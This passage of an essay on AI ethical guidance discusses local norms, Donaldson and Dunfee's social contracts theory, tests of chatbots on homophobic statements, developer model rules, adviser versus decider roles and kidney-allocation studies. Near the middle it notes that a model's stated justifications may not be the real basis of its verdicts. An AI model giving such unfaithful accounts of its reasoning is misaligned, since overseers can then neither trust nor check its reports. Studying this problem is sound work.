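Policies that discourage people from reporting harm are especially serious because they also hide evidence of problems. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that at least 87% of the whistleblowers had apparently moral reasons for speaking up. Fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubts that anyone would act each appeared in 40% to 80% of cases, and reporting harmed people's careers in 43% to 57%. The study includes only people who spoke up, so it cannot show how many others stayed silent. The law does not always help whistleblowers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that releasing an AI model without following the company's own safety protocol may be clearly risky without breaking any law.

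Professional codes offer some protection because the employer does not write them. Under the accountancy standards in ContextAdapt, an accountant who suspects that a company is breaking the law must first try to resolve the matter internally, then escalate it. The accountant may go to an outside authority if those channels are exhausted, the matter is serious enough and disclosure is in the public interest. A chatbot could explain this process even if the company's handbook mentions only the line manager. It would also need to warn the accountant about retaliation, because a hostile workplace affects how to report safely, even if its rules deserve no respect.

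The employer may also control the tool. A hospital could use the chatbot's system prompt to direct every safety concern to the line manager, including concerns about that manager. A nurse who asked for advice would have no way of knowing about the instruction. Similarly, Yamani and colleagues warn that a company could use their own tool to generate a list of ethics requirements to satisfy regulators or improve its marketing, without consulting the people the product affects.

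## When guidance should follow local norms, and how it can be fitted to them

A workplace's habit of hiding problems is no reason for an adviser to recommend hiding them. But most local norms are less objectionable, and guidance that ignored them would often be wrong.

### Reasons to follow local norms

Social norms can create duties. In an example from the philosopher Lovett, older relatives in England mostly stay out of a young adult's love life, while those in China have more freedom to press their views. Lovett doubts that either set of relatives acts wrongly, because the two countries have different rules about family pressure. A chatbot that applied the English rule to an aunt in Chengdu and told her not to interfere could be inventing a duty.

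Local norms can also contain knowledge that an outsider lacks. A village may forbid fishing in its lagoon for two months a year and give only a religious reason, yet the ban may protect the fish while they spawn. A model trained mostly on text written elsewhere might treat the ban as safe to ignore.

Communities also have a better claim than an AI company in California to decide how they greet their elders or divide the cost of a funeral. Because one model answers millions of people, its guidance could gradually displace local norms.

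### Where deference should stop

These reasons are much weaker when a norm serves some people in a community at the expense of others. The fishing ban protects everyone's food, but a custom that stops widows from inheriting land mainly benefits their husbands' brothers. The widows may follow it because they have no choice. Vicsek, Zajko and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-cultural challenges in generative AI*, object to cultural relativism partly because it treats culture as consensus and overlooks the coercion and propaganda behind some norms.

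Deference to local norms also fails people who want to question their own society. Suppose a 19-year-old student asks a chatbot whether she may refuse to leave university for a marriage her parents have arranged. She already knows what her neighbours think. If the chatbot replies that her culture values obedience, it takes her parents' side without answering her question.

She does need a chatbot that knows the local norms, though, because refusing openly may be dangerous. Vicsek and colleagues cite earlier research in which many queer users found chatbots' replies supportive, but some of the advice could have put people at risk in conservative societies. A good answer could adapt its practical advice to the local norm without changing its moral verdict, by telling the student that she is entitled to refuse but should arrange somewhere safe to stay first.

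It may be unclear which community's norms apply to travellers and migrants. A Dutch engineer posted to Riyadh should probably follow Saudi customs on greetings, since doing so takes little effort and shows respect, but that is no reason to pass over women for promotion. A Moroccan widow in Rotterdam may want to mourn as her mother did, while her children prefer a shorter period of mourning. Knowing that the family lives in the Netherlands would not help a chatbot much in advising them.

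### Integrative social contracts theory

The best-known attempt to say which local norms deserve respect comes from business ethics. Donaldson and Dunfee (1995), in *Integrative Social Contracts Theory*, argued that the field lacked a theory precise enough for problems such as hostile takeovers and plant relocations. Theirs runs as follows:

1. Imagine that everyone who takes part in economic life had to agree on basic terms for business ethics. They would know that nobody can work out the right rules for every market in advance, and they would want the freedom to join communities with rules of their own.
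2. They would therefore give each community, such as a company, an industry or a country, a "moral free space" in which to set its own norms.
3. A community's norm is authentic only if most members follow and approve of it, and if members are free to speak against it and to leave.
4. An authentic norm is legitimate, and binds the members, only if it is compatible with hypernorms, which are standards that bind everyone. A convergence of religious, philosophical and cultural beliefs is a clue that a hypernorm exists.
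5. If two legitimate norms conflict, rough priority rules apply. For example, a community can normally settle matters that have little effect on outsiders.

According to Freeman and Harris (2009), Donaldson and Dunfee want universal principles to avoid relativism, but they also want communities to shape what counts as acceptable. Donaldson and Dunfee's theory is meant to resolve this tension.

#### Gifts in business

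Suppose a British sales manager in Shanghai asks a chatbot whether to send a customer's purchasing officer a box of mooncakes for the Mid-Autumn Festival. Such gifts are customary, most people approve of them, and anyone who dislikes the custom can say so. A modest box violates no plausible hypernorm, so the manager may send it. But if the customer's company forbids its staff to accept gifts, that rule should take priority, because the gift could affect the company's interests.

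Giving the officer cash in the week before they award a contract fails the test. Even if such payments are common, many of the people who make them may disapprove of them, which would mean the practice is not an authentic norm. The payment also gives the officer a reason to betray their employer, who has not agreed to it.

The hard cases lie between the mooncakes and the envelope. Graycar and Jancsics (2017) point out in *Gift giving and corruption* that people usually see gifts as part of a social relationship and bribes as attempts to influence a decision, but the line is often unclear. A hamper for a good customer may be both, so people everywhere could accept a hypernorm against bribery and still disagree about the hamper.

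There is some evidence that people reason in line with the theory. *Does national context matter in ethical decision making?* compared Americans working in Russia with Americans working in the United States. The two groups had similar views on situations involving hypernorms and different views on those involving local norms. But everyone surveyed was American, so the shared views may be American rather than universal.

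#### Discrimination

The theory does worse on discrimination. Suppose a German bank opens a branch in a country where employers dismiss women when they marry, and most people there approve. Whether the bank may do the same seems to depend on whether a hypernorm forbids it. In *Social Contract Theory and Gender Discrimination*, Mayer and Cava (1995) examined what Donaldson and Dunfee had written by then and found no hypernorm that would make even the most blatant sex discrimination unethical in a country that tolerated it.

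Looking for hypernorms where beliefs converge is a problem because people often disagree about the groups that most need protection. Views on homosexuality differed so widely between countries in the Pew survey that convergence cannot provide a hypernorm on it.

Human rights documents, the obvious alternative, are also disputed and incomplete. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) rules out distinctions by sex but does not mention sexual orientation. Eight states, including Saudi Arabia and the Soviet Union, abstained in the vote on it. Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026), in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, note that critics accuse even the Declaration of favouring Western liberal values. Vicsek and colleagues respond that Western countries also violate human rights, for example at Guantanamo, which shows that the standards matter everywhere. In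 any case, a standard's Western origin would not show that it is mistaken.

Other critics object that two philosophers cannot establish a universal norm by imagining what everyone would agree to, and should consult the people it affects. Donaldson later accepted that he and Dunfee had neglected this. One revision of the theory relies instead on the international standards a company has actually signed up to. That produces a definite list, but a company could avoid an inconvenient standard by not signing up to it.

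Donaldson and Dunfee's third step may offer more protection here than the hypernorms do. Gay people in Russia and Saudi Arabia cannot safely argue against the norms that condemn them, so those norms are not authentic, however many people approve of them. The step offers no protection where people can object freely and the majority still favours discrimination. There the theory needs a hypernorm, and its defenders have to argue for it on its merits rather than count who already agrees.

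### How ChatGPT and Bard answered homophobic statements

In February 2024, Vicsek and colleagues tested how ChatGPT 3.5 and Google's Bard (since renamed Gemini) replied to eight hostile statements, such as "I am of the view that being gay is wrong". In some versions, the user also claimed to live in Russia or Saudi Arabia, or to be an Orthodox Christian or a conservative Muslim. The researchers entered each of the 40 versions ten times into each chatbot and sorted the 800 replies by content.

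The table's percentages are shares of all the words in the replies. "Relativist" text said that opinions vary by culture or religion and that all of them should be respected.

| What the user added | ChatGPT: explicit support for gay people | ChatGPT: relativist | Bard: explicit support for gay people | Bard: support based on human rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14% | 13% | 54% | 20% |
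| Lives in Saudi Arabia | 9% | 18% | 53% | 24% |
| Lives in Russia | 11% | 17% | 54% | 24% |
| Conservative Muslim | 8% | 24% | 28% | 5% |
| Orthodox Christian | 8% | 11% | 28% | 6% |

ChatGPT leaned towards cultural relativism and Bard towards human rights, but Bard was firm only when the user named a country. For religious users, the share of its text that explicitly supported gay people fell by almost half.

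Part of that fall is due to the measure, because Bard wrote longer replies when the user gave a background. The paper's figures imply about 5,700 words of explicit support across the 80 replies with no background, 4,900 for Orthodox Christians and 3,800 for conservative Muslims. So for Orthodox Christians, Bard mostly added other material around its support. Neither chatbot began endorsing hostility, since explicit support for anti-gay opinions stayed below 2% of the text in every version.

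ChatGPT's relativism was also partly formulaic. When the researchers gave it statements in favour of gay rights, it again replied that people should respect diverse opinions.

Every user in the main test stated the hostile view as their own, so the results do not show whether the models deferred to the culture or to the user. A gay teenager in Riyadh who asked for help might have received very different replies. The study also used only English, and newer models have long since replaced the two it tested.

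### Telling the model which norms apply

Cultural prompting means telling a model to answer as, or for, a person from a named country or culture. Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*, gave five OpenAI models ten survey questions and told them to reply as an average person from each of 107 countries and territories. The instruction brought the answers of the three newest models, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, closer to local opinion in 71% to 81% of places. In the others, it did not help or made the match worse.

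Naming a country has less predictable effects in other models. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) measured how probable models found pairs of sentences such as "In Egypt, divorce is always justifiable" and "In Egypt, divorce is never justifiable". The scores correlated with the World Values Survey at 0.44 for Google's Gemma-9 but at −0.33 for the much larger Llama2-70. The study set unanswered survey questions to zero before averaging, on a scale that starts at 1. Unless it excluded those zeros, a country where many people declined to answer would look stricter than it is.

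Matching average opinion more closely can still produce bad advice. If a doctor in Los Angeles told a model to answer as an elderly Korean American would, it might recommend leaving the news to the family, although nearly half of that group thought the patient should be told. Wedgwood and colleagues found that newer models mostly treat prediction and advice as different tasks, so a developer who uses cultural prompting also has to decide whether users want to know what their compatriots would say or want advice that takes account of where they live.

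An organisation can instead put its own code in the system prompt, or let the model search it. Since models make far more mistakes when several policies apply at once, stating which rule takes priority and when each was last revised should help. The model also has to identify cases the code doesn't cover. If a hospital's disclosure policy covers only adults and the patient is 16, the model should point this out rather than apply the policy anyway.

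A model may also interpret a local document using foreign assumptions. In 2021, Johnson and colleagues asked an early version of GPT-3 to summarise texts from several cultures, before OpenAI had done much to align it. The model described Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty, and summarised a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel as a call for immigration control. It preserved the values in United Nations and UNESCO documents better. The researchers suggest that wording negotiated by many countries is harder to distort, though GPT-3 may simply have seen more text like it in training. Current models follow documents far more faithfully, but a hospital could still ask its chatbot to restate the policy and check the result.

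### Asking for facts and stating assumptions

The most useful question a model can ask is about whichever fact would change its answer, and this is often not the user's country. In the diagnosis case, "Has the patient said how much they want to hear?" would usually be a better first question than "Where do you work?"

A simple comparison shows when a question is worth the trouble. Let *p* be the chance that the model's assumption is wrong, *h* the harm that would follow if it is, and *c* the cost of asking. If the user's reply would correct the mistake, the model should ask when

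p × h > c

A model that is fairly sure of its assumption should sometimes ask the user anyway, because the harm a mistake could do matters as well as its probability. A 5% chance of error justifies a question if the mistake could expose a German doctor to prosecution, but not if it concerns the colour of a tie. Nobody can measure the probability or the harm precisely.

Asking the user fails if they do not know the answer or have a stake in it. Relatives who want the doctor to stay silent may sincerely report that the patient "would never want to know". Few tests let models ask questions, so there is little evidence on how well they choose them.

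Stating an assumption also works for facts other than the country, as in "I am assuming that your patient has asked for the diagnosis". A general warning that customs vary between cultures is much less useful, because the doctor still would not know which custom matters or how the answer would change.

### Presenting several reasonable views

People may disagree even when they know all the facts. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can reflect such disagreement. One of these, Overton pluralism, is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that people accept as reasonable in public debate.

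| Form of pluralism | What the model does | Example from the diagnosis case |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents the range of reasonable answers in one reply | Gives the reasons for telling the patient first and for letting the family lead |
| Steerable | Answers from a perspective that someone has chosen | Answers as a Catholic or a Confucian ethicist would |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as people in a population do | Recommends telling the patient in 47 conversations out of 100 if 47% of the population agree |

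Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating surveys but is a poor basis for advice, because two doctors with identical patients could receive opposite recommendations by chance. Sorensen and colleagues also found that training models to be helpful and safe tended to make their answers match the spread of human opinion less closely.

Cultural prompting is a form of steerable pluralism. Steering lets a Catholic hospital get advice that fits its mission, but it also lets the student's father ask for arguments that she must obey him. A developer therefore has to decide which perspectives a model should refuse to adopt, and that decision again requires something like a hypernorm.

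Overton pluralism leaves the choice to the user, and would probably serve the student better than a single verdict based on local opinion. But someone has to decide which views are reasonable. If a developer includes only the views accepted in the student's town, the view that she may refuse could be missing. A list of views can also fail to help a busy doctor decide. The model can reduce this problem by explaining which facts would favour each view, such as the patient having already asked for the truth.

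### Training on wider populations

Prompts can draw only on what a model has already learned, but developers can change whose judgments it learns from. For the PRISM project, Kirk and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of 21 language models from 1,500 people in 75 countries. When OpenAI announced an earlier version of its rules for models, it reported a pilot in which about 1,000 people gave their views.

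PRISM averages 20 people per country, too few to represent any country's range of opinion. If a developer then combines everyone's ratings into a single score, larger groups outvote smaller ones. A bigger sample would not prevent this, and it would also include each majority's prejudices about its minorities.

The uniform responses that developers hope to reduce may also get higher ratings, as uniform stories did in Wu and Piper's study. Even a model that knew every country's norms perfectly would need to work out which applied to the user.

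### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI publish the rules they want their models to follow. The table compares Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026) with OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version). OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the *Model Spec* as the company's formal framework for model behaviour.

| Subject | Claude's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
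|---|---|---|
| Moral questions on which reasonable people disagree | Give balanced information and generally do not volunteer an opinion | Give context, including laws and cultural views, generally without taking a stance |
| Limits on neutrality | Keep to basic norms that most people share, such as opposition to torture and exploitation | State clearly that violations of fundamental human rights are wrong, even if local opinion differs |
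| Law | Respect the rule of law, but treat conscience as a backstop if the law would permit something catastrophic | Comply with applicable law |

OpenAI revised the Model Spec in August 2026, but the main changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern other subjects, such as teenagers and false premises.

Anthropic and OpenAI both leave room for disagreement above a universal minimum, much as Donaldson and Dunfee do, but they describe the minimum differently. Anthropic's appeal to widely shared norms is open to the objection from discrimination, because such norms may do little to protect a group that most people dislike. OpenAI's appeal to human rights protects such groups better, but it depends on which rights count as fundamental. If a user in Riyadh asks whether it is wrong to be gay, a model could treat this as a question of rights or as one on which cultures legitimately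 differ.

Anthropic also wants people from many ethical traditions to find Claude's conduct "nuanced, sensible, open-minded, and culturally savvy". In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the commentator Zvi asks what the constitution means by "ethics", a word it uses often. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* recommends that Anthropic cite the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights and other human rights law. Citing these would make the minimum more definite, but governments would still dispute how it applies to sexuality.

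Local law could put more pressure on these rules than local opinion does. In 2025, OpenAI announced plans for versions of ChatGPT adapted to individual countries. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says local relevance includes respecting local laws and reflecting cultural norms and values. Vicsek and colleagues ask whether the global standards behind such versions will protect vulnerable groups.

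Suppose a government forbids chatbots to describe homosexuality favourably. In the Model Spec, OpenAI promises to be open about significant changes it makes because of local laws, especially those that could affect fundamental human rights. The gay teenager in Riyadh might then learn that the law had changed ChatGPT's answers, but would still not get the advice it had blocked. The promise also covers only OpenAI's own consumer products, so a school or phone company that built a chatbot on the same model could leave its users unaware of the change.

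## The case for advisers rather than deciders

Some guidance will be wrong for the place where someone uses it, however carefully a developer fits it to local norms. The harm this causes depends partly on whether anyone considers the output before it takes effect. A tool is an adviser if someone weighs its output before deciding, and a decider if its output takes effect without that review.

The same model can be an adviser, a decider or something in between. If a chatbot recommends telling a dying patient the diagnosis and the doctor thinks it over, the chatbot is an adviser. If the hospital connects it to the patient messaging system and the diagnosis goes out automatically, it is a decider.

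| Role | What the tool does in the diagnosis case | Who weighs the output |
|---|---|---|
| Questioner | Asks what the patient has said, and recommends nothing | The doctor answers the questions and reaches a view alone |
| Adviser | Recommends telling the patient | The doctor, before acting |
| Second opinion | Gives its view after the doctor has recorded one | The doctor, who has a view to compare it with |
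| Default | Sends the message tomorrow unless the doctor cancels it | The doctor, if they look in time |
| Decision open to appeal | Sends the message, and the patient can complain | A reviewer, afterwards, if someone complains |
| Decider | Sends the message | Nobody |

A default that a doctor never looks at works as a decider, and so does an adviser whose recommendations the doctor signs without reading. A right of appeal is worth most when someone can reverse the decision, so it helps more with a wrong bill, which a hospital can refund, than with the decision to tell a patient a diagnosis, which the hospital can't undo.

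### The argument

The case for advisers has four premises:

1. The right answer often depends on local facts that the tool lacks.
2. Someone on the spot can supply those facts and notice when an answer does not fit.
3. A decision that binds other people needs someone who can give reasons for it and answer for it.
4. Where reasonable people disagree, the choice belongs to those it affects or to a legitimate authority.

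It follows, according to the argument, that tools should advise and people should decide.

Models apparently don't give better answers when they advise than when they decide, and none of the premises implies that they would. In ContextAdapt, the test of professional duties, models scored almost the same in both roles, with a gap of at most 1.3 points whichever of the three AI judges Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi used. The case for advisers therefore has to rest on what people do with the answer.

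### Local facts and the person on the spot

Organisations can weaken the first premise by giving tools more information. A hospital could give its chatbot the patient's record, the disclosure policy and the relevant law. The chatbot might then have more information about the patient than a doctor who has just come on shift. But the record may not mention that the patient changes the subject whenever a nurse brings up the test results.

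The second premise depends on the person on the spot using such knowledge well. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, argue that people often fall short of their own moral standards because they overlook information, fail to apply their principles and lack the will to act on their conclusions. For example, governments imposed military quarantines during outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s, but not for HIV, tuberculosis or malaria, which caused more illness. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, also see AI as a possible remedy for moral errors caused by ignorance, confusion and bias.

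Whether a human reviewer improves on a tool depends on how often each of them is wrong. Let *a* be the share of cases the tool gets right, *c* the share of its mistakes that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its right answers that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Review makes the decisions more accurate when

c(1 − a) > w × a

Review is most useful where guidance transfers badly. Suppose a tool is right in 90 cases out of 100, and a reviewer corrects half of its ten mistakes but overrides a tenth of its right answers. The reviewer gains five cases and loses nine, so the number of right answers falls to 86. In a country where the tool is right in only 77 cases, the same reviewer gains about 11 or 12 and loses about eight, so the number rises to about 81.

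*c* and *w* also depend on the kind of mistake. Local knowledge helps people catch some mistakes. An accountant in Toronto, for example, is likely to notice that a chatbot has applied American tax rules. But a manager who shares a local prejudice against married women may override sound advice to promote one, and that kind of mistake needs a reviewer from outside.

Some tools leave the reviewer little room to use local knowledge. *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (2024) gives the example of a company whose transport departments all use the same route-planning software. The software's preset parameters and simplified picture of the routes make it hard for each department to consider local social and cultural conditions and protect its drivers from harms the software doesn't show. Giving a person the final decision achieves little if that person cannot change the relevant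 settings.

An AI's mistakes can still do harm when it only advises. A doctor in Germany who weighs a chatbot's advice carefully can still break the law if the advice is based on Californian rules and the doctor has no reason to suspect this. Many people who ask a chatbot for personal guidance have nobody else to check the answer, and a popular chatbot can repeat the same mistake to thousands of them.

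### Giving reasons and taking responsibility

The third premise does not require a person to weigh every output. A tax office that automatically fines people who file late can publish its rule, explain each fine and hear appeals. Officials weighed the rule when they adopted it, and they can answer for it. They would find it harder to answer for a language model's decision, because nobody can state the rule that produced it.

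Jeffrey Byrnes and Michael Robinson develop this worry in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*, which opposes plans to replace hospital ethicists with software. They describe a 17-year-old, HIV-positive since birth, who began refusing his antiretroviral drugs. His nurses did not want to leave him untreated or force the drugs on him. The hospital's ethicist explained that forcing a single life-saving dose on a patient can be right, but this patient would need two forced doses a day indefinitely, and the long-term benefit depended on his cooperation. The staff could then explain the decision to his family.

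Suppose a program had recommended respecting his refusal, and had shown that it gave more weight to autonomy than to health. Byrnes and Robinson compare this to explaining a football result by saying that the winners scored more points. The staff would still not know why autonomy mattered more here than in the case of a single dose.

A chatbot could write an explanation of the program's verdict. Byrnes and Robinson compare this to an obstetrician who recommends a caesarean because he wants to play golf, then searches online for respectable reasons. The reasons may be good, but they are not why he recommended the operation.

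A model that produces both the recommendation and the reasons has a similar weakness, since the reasons may not reflect what led to the recommendation. None of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed tested whether models' justifications were the real basis of their verdicts. This problem is more serious for deciders than for advisers, because nobody else has adopted a decider's reasons, so they have to be the ones that led to its decision. If a nurse checks an adviser's argument about twice-daily force and finds it convincing, it becomes the nurse's own reason and can justify the decision whatever happened inside the model.

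#### The dilemma about authority

Byrnes and Robinson also argue that a hospital could not give such a program the right amount of authority. If staff may ignore its recommendations, they will follow only the ones they already agree with, so there is little point in consulting it. If they must follow them, nothing stops the program's mistakes from reaching patients. The hospital could employ ethicists to check each recommendation but would then lose the savings that made the program attractive.

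The first half of this dilemma leaves out what people can learn from a disagreement. Suppose a doctor and a tool each get 80 out of 100 yes-or-no cases right, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in 32 cases and both be wrong in four. If the doctor can only guess who is right when they disagree, 16 of those 32 decisions will be wrong. Adding the four shared mistakes gives 20 wrong decisions, the same as without the tool, so Byrnes and Robinson are right that the tool adds nothing in this case. But if an ethicist looks more closely at each disagreement and finds the right answer, only the four shared mistakes remain, and the ethicist has to review 32 cases instead of 100.

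Real doctors and tools would make the same mistakes more often than this because, as Byrnes and Robinson point out, the program's verdict depends on how the clinician describes the case. A doctor who doesn't realise that the patient has asked for the truth will leave it out, and the tool's verdict will then probably match the doctor's.

Hospital staff may ignore a human ethicist too, but Byrnes and Robinson reply that an ethicist gives reasons, which puts pressure on staff to answer them, and learns about the case from the conversation. The two sides can then reach a shared decision. Byrnes and Robinson were criticising a program that learns from labelled cases and returns a verdict. A current chatbot can do much more of what they say an ethicist does, including asking questions and responding to objections. It still relies on what the staff tell it, whereas an ethicist can talk to the patient.

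The hospital also has to settle who answers for mistakes. Byrnes and Robinson think the more authority the hospital gives the tool, the less responsibility staff should bear for following it. Calling the tool an adviser can hide this problem if the developer says the nurse made the decision and the nurse says the hospital expected staff to follow the tool.

### Choices on which reasonable people disagree

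People disagree about which patients should get a donated kidney first. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave language models choices that people had already made in earlier studies. One set had 14 choices, each between two patients who differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependants. The researchers ran the set 60 times with each model. People chose the less popular patient in 17.3% of answers. For the eight models whose figures the paper lists, the share ranged from 0.2% to 6.2%.

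When the researchers added the option to flip a coin, people used it in nearly every scenario, but models hardly ever did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most, though still much less than people. Rewording the option, even to "I need more information", made little difference overall. This is worrying for ethical guidance, because a missing fact may decide the case.

Some models also base their decisions on a single factor. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. People usually favoured younger patients too, but might choose an older one if the younger drank heavily and had a history of cancer.

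The first of these results does not show that people were unsure, because a group with firm but different opinions would also produce a spread of answers. Sixty answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from a group. The coin-flip result is more direct, but its meaning is also uncertain. Hadi Hosseini, who led the study, suggests in Fetzer (2026), *Who gets the kidney?*, that people may express indecision because they do not want to accept agency. Somebody still has to receive the kidney, and consistency can be a merit in a decider because patients with the same claims should get the same treatment whoever is on duty.

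Further training improved the models' predictions, but they still could not reliably predict when a person would flip a coin instead of choosing. The researchers trained four open models on 3,960 choices by 132 people. The best of them, Qwen-3-14B, then predicted 66% of the same people's other choices when a coin flip was allowed, up from 45%. The models also chose the coin flip more often after training, but most of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases in which the person had flipped.

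#### Newer models and patients' past behaviour

The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025. A follow-up, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), tested 12 newer models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. The two patients competing for a kidney were alike except that one had a history of heavy drinking, drug use or smoking. Most people (67.6%) gave the kidney to the other patient. Models did so in only 9.4% of answers with extended reasoning and 24.7% without it. They mostly chose to allocate the kidney at random.

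This seems to express a definite principle, though it looks like the indecision that the earlier models lacked. On a seven-point scale, the models rated the unfairness of allocating by past behaviour at 5.6, compared with 3.9 for people. Models and people both judged patients responsible for their behaviour, but the models judged that this should not affect who got the kidney. A clinician who saw a model judge a patient responsible might therefore be surprised by its recommendation.

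The models may have the better view. As Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge, there is no consensus that allocating by behaviour is justified, and participants in the original studies were members of the public with no specified medical training. But a hospital that let a model allocate kidneys would settle a dispute about blame that the public has not yet decided.

The fourth premise therefore rules out leaving the choice to the model's developer, but it doesn't give the doctor on duty special standing either. In the kidney case, the legitimate authority would usually be a transplant body that can consult the public and defend its rule. That body could have a program apply the rule, with a right to appeal any decision a doctor can still correct. Patients have the best claim to decide how much to hear about their illness, and a decider would take that choice away even if it usually guessed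 their preference correctly.

### Two designs for a moral adviser

Giubilini and Savulescu want an adviser to work from the user's own values. The user states their principles or answers questions that reveal them, and the program gathers the relevant facts and ranks the options. Someone who cares about animal welfare, for instance, could ask where to eat, and the program would suggest a restaurant that avoids meat from intensive farms.

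The design adapts an idea from the philosopher Roderick Firth, who in 1952 analysed moral statements in terms of how an ideal observer would react. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Giubilini and Savulescu's program would share some of these qualities, but its advice would depend on the user's principles, so people with different principles would get different advice.

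Advice based on the user's values avoids imposing the developer's values on everyone. But a doctor deciding whether to disclose a diagnosis should follow the patient's wishes, so a program that knew only the doctor's values would use the wrong ones. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that partners or friends could share their values with the program. This would help with choosing a restaurant, but less so in a hospital, where the patient may be too ill to enter theirs.

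They would also have experts build in "moral filters", such as a bar on advice to kill or steal. They accept that this would make the program unreliable in rare cases, such as when theft would save someone from starvation. They justify the filters by pointing out that Western societies already enforce basic principles such as tolerance and the protection of life. A developer outside the West would need to show that these principles apply there too, or make a different argument.

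The program would sometimes give advice the user finds hard to accept. For example, it might advise a committed utilitarian to give away half their income. The user could follow the advice, give away a third instead, or conclude that utilitarianism is too demanding. Giubilini and Savulescu consider this a benefit because it makes people reconsider both their principles and their intuitions.

In 2020, the philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers objected that an adviser of this kind leaves the user too passive, because the program does most of the thinking once the user has chosen some values. They proposed a Socratic assistant that would question the user's reasons, check facts and logic, and ask what the user means by important terms, but leave the user to reach the conclusion.

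In the diagnosis case, such an assistant might ask, "Did the patient tell you that, or did the family?" The doctor's answer supplies a local fact that the assistant would have had to assume if it had simply given a verdict. The same question also works in countries with different laws and customs, as long as the doctor knows the local ones.

However, questions are a poor substitute for information the doctor lacks. A German doctor whose epileptic patient insists on driving needs to know that the law expects the doctor to try persuasion before reporting the patient. Asking the doctor what the law requires would waste time. Questions can also carry assumptions. If an assistant always asks what patients want to know but never who they want to make the decisions, it assumes that they want to decide for themselves. A useful adviser would state the settled rules plainly and save its questions for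 the facts and values that only the people involved can supply.

### What each role demands of a model

Advisers and deciders both need moral competence, but they face different problems. Snoswell and colleagues argue that a good adviser should not depend on the user to organise the problem for it, though it can at least ask a follow-up question. A system that acts alone has to pick out what matters from a large amount of unsorted information, and may have to investigate further. The only exception would be a system that its developers confine so tightly that they can foresee every ethical issue it will face. Snoswell and colleagues judged that only one of the 69 papers they surveyed gave models unsorted information.

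In their view, a reasonable agent gives acceptable, well-reasoned answers, treats similar cases alike, and makes only reasonable mistakes. The last requirement matters most for a decider, because nobody checks each output. If people can predict the kind of mistake the system makes, they can still take precautions.

#### How well models reason about dilemmas

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests models' moral reasoning as both advisers and deciders, using 1,000 dilemmas. In 59% of them the model advises someone, such as a person wondering whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend made with care. In the rest the model decides what to do itself, for instance as a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three specialists in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about these cases and weighted each by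 importance.

The researchers then scored the reasoning that 14 models produced before answering:

| What the criteria cover | Average share satisfied |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful or illegal advice | 81.1% |
| Clear reasoning | 53.6% |
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7% |
| Helping the person to act | 50.1% |
| Weighing considerations against each other logically | 47.9% |

The paper's text gives a lower average for the last row, 41.5%. Some companies release only a summary of a model's reasoning, so a consideration missing from the summary may have been in the full reasoning.

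In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the test makes models look worse than they are. They gave models the philosophers' task of writing criteria for each dilemma. On a sample of 100 cases, lists from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro included 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' points. The same models' ordinary answers had scored only 68% to 72%. The models could evidently identify many considerations that they left out when they answered freely.

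Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should reflect what most good answers would include. After they had these criteria rewritten, the average score of 13 models' existing answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3. This increase is weaker evidence because broader criteria are easier to satisfy, and GPT-5.4 proposed the changes and was one of the models scored. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, reached 89.0, so the revised test barely separates strong models from weak ones.

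However, the original criteria seem to have been demanding. In a check on 30 cases, Chiu and colleagues asked specialists to write high-quality reasoning of about 500 words, which scored an average of only 0.53 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect.

This evidence supports using models as advisers more than as deciders. A list of relevant considerations can help a doctor who has overlooked one, even if the model weighs them badly, because the doctor still makes the judgement. A model that decides has to weigh them itself, and Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that scoring against such criteria cannot establish whether a recommendation follows from the considerations behind it. The benchmark also does not test transfer. About 72% of the specialists came from the United States or Britain, so a model could satisfy their criteria and still rank autonomy too high for a patient elsewhere who wants the family to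 decide.

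## Whether advice remains advice in practice

The case for AI advisers assumes that people weigh the advice they receive. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, researchers have tested how people respond to moral advice from chatbots.

### How far AI advice moves people

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl describe asking ChatGPT, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They worded the question in several ways, and ChatGPT argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed US residents one of these answers each and asked them to judge the Switch or Footbridge version of the trolley problem. Participants' judgments followed the answer they had read, and in Footbridge the advice reversed the majority view. Telling participants that the advice came from ChatGPT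 rather than "a moral advisor" made little difference.

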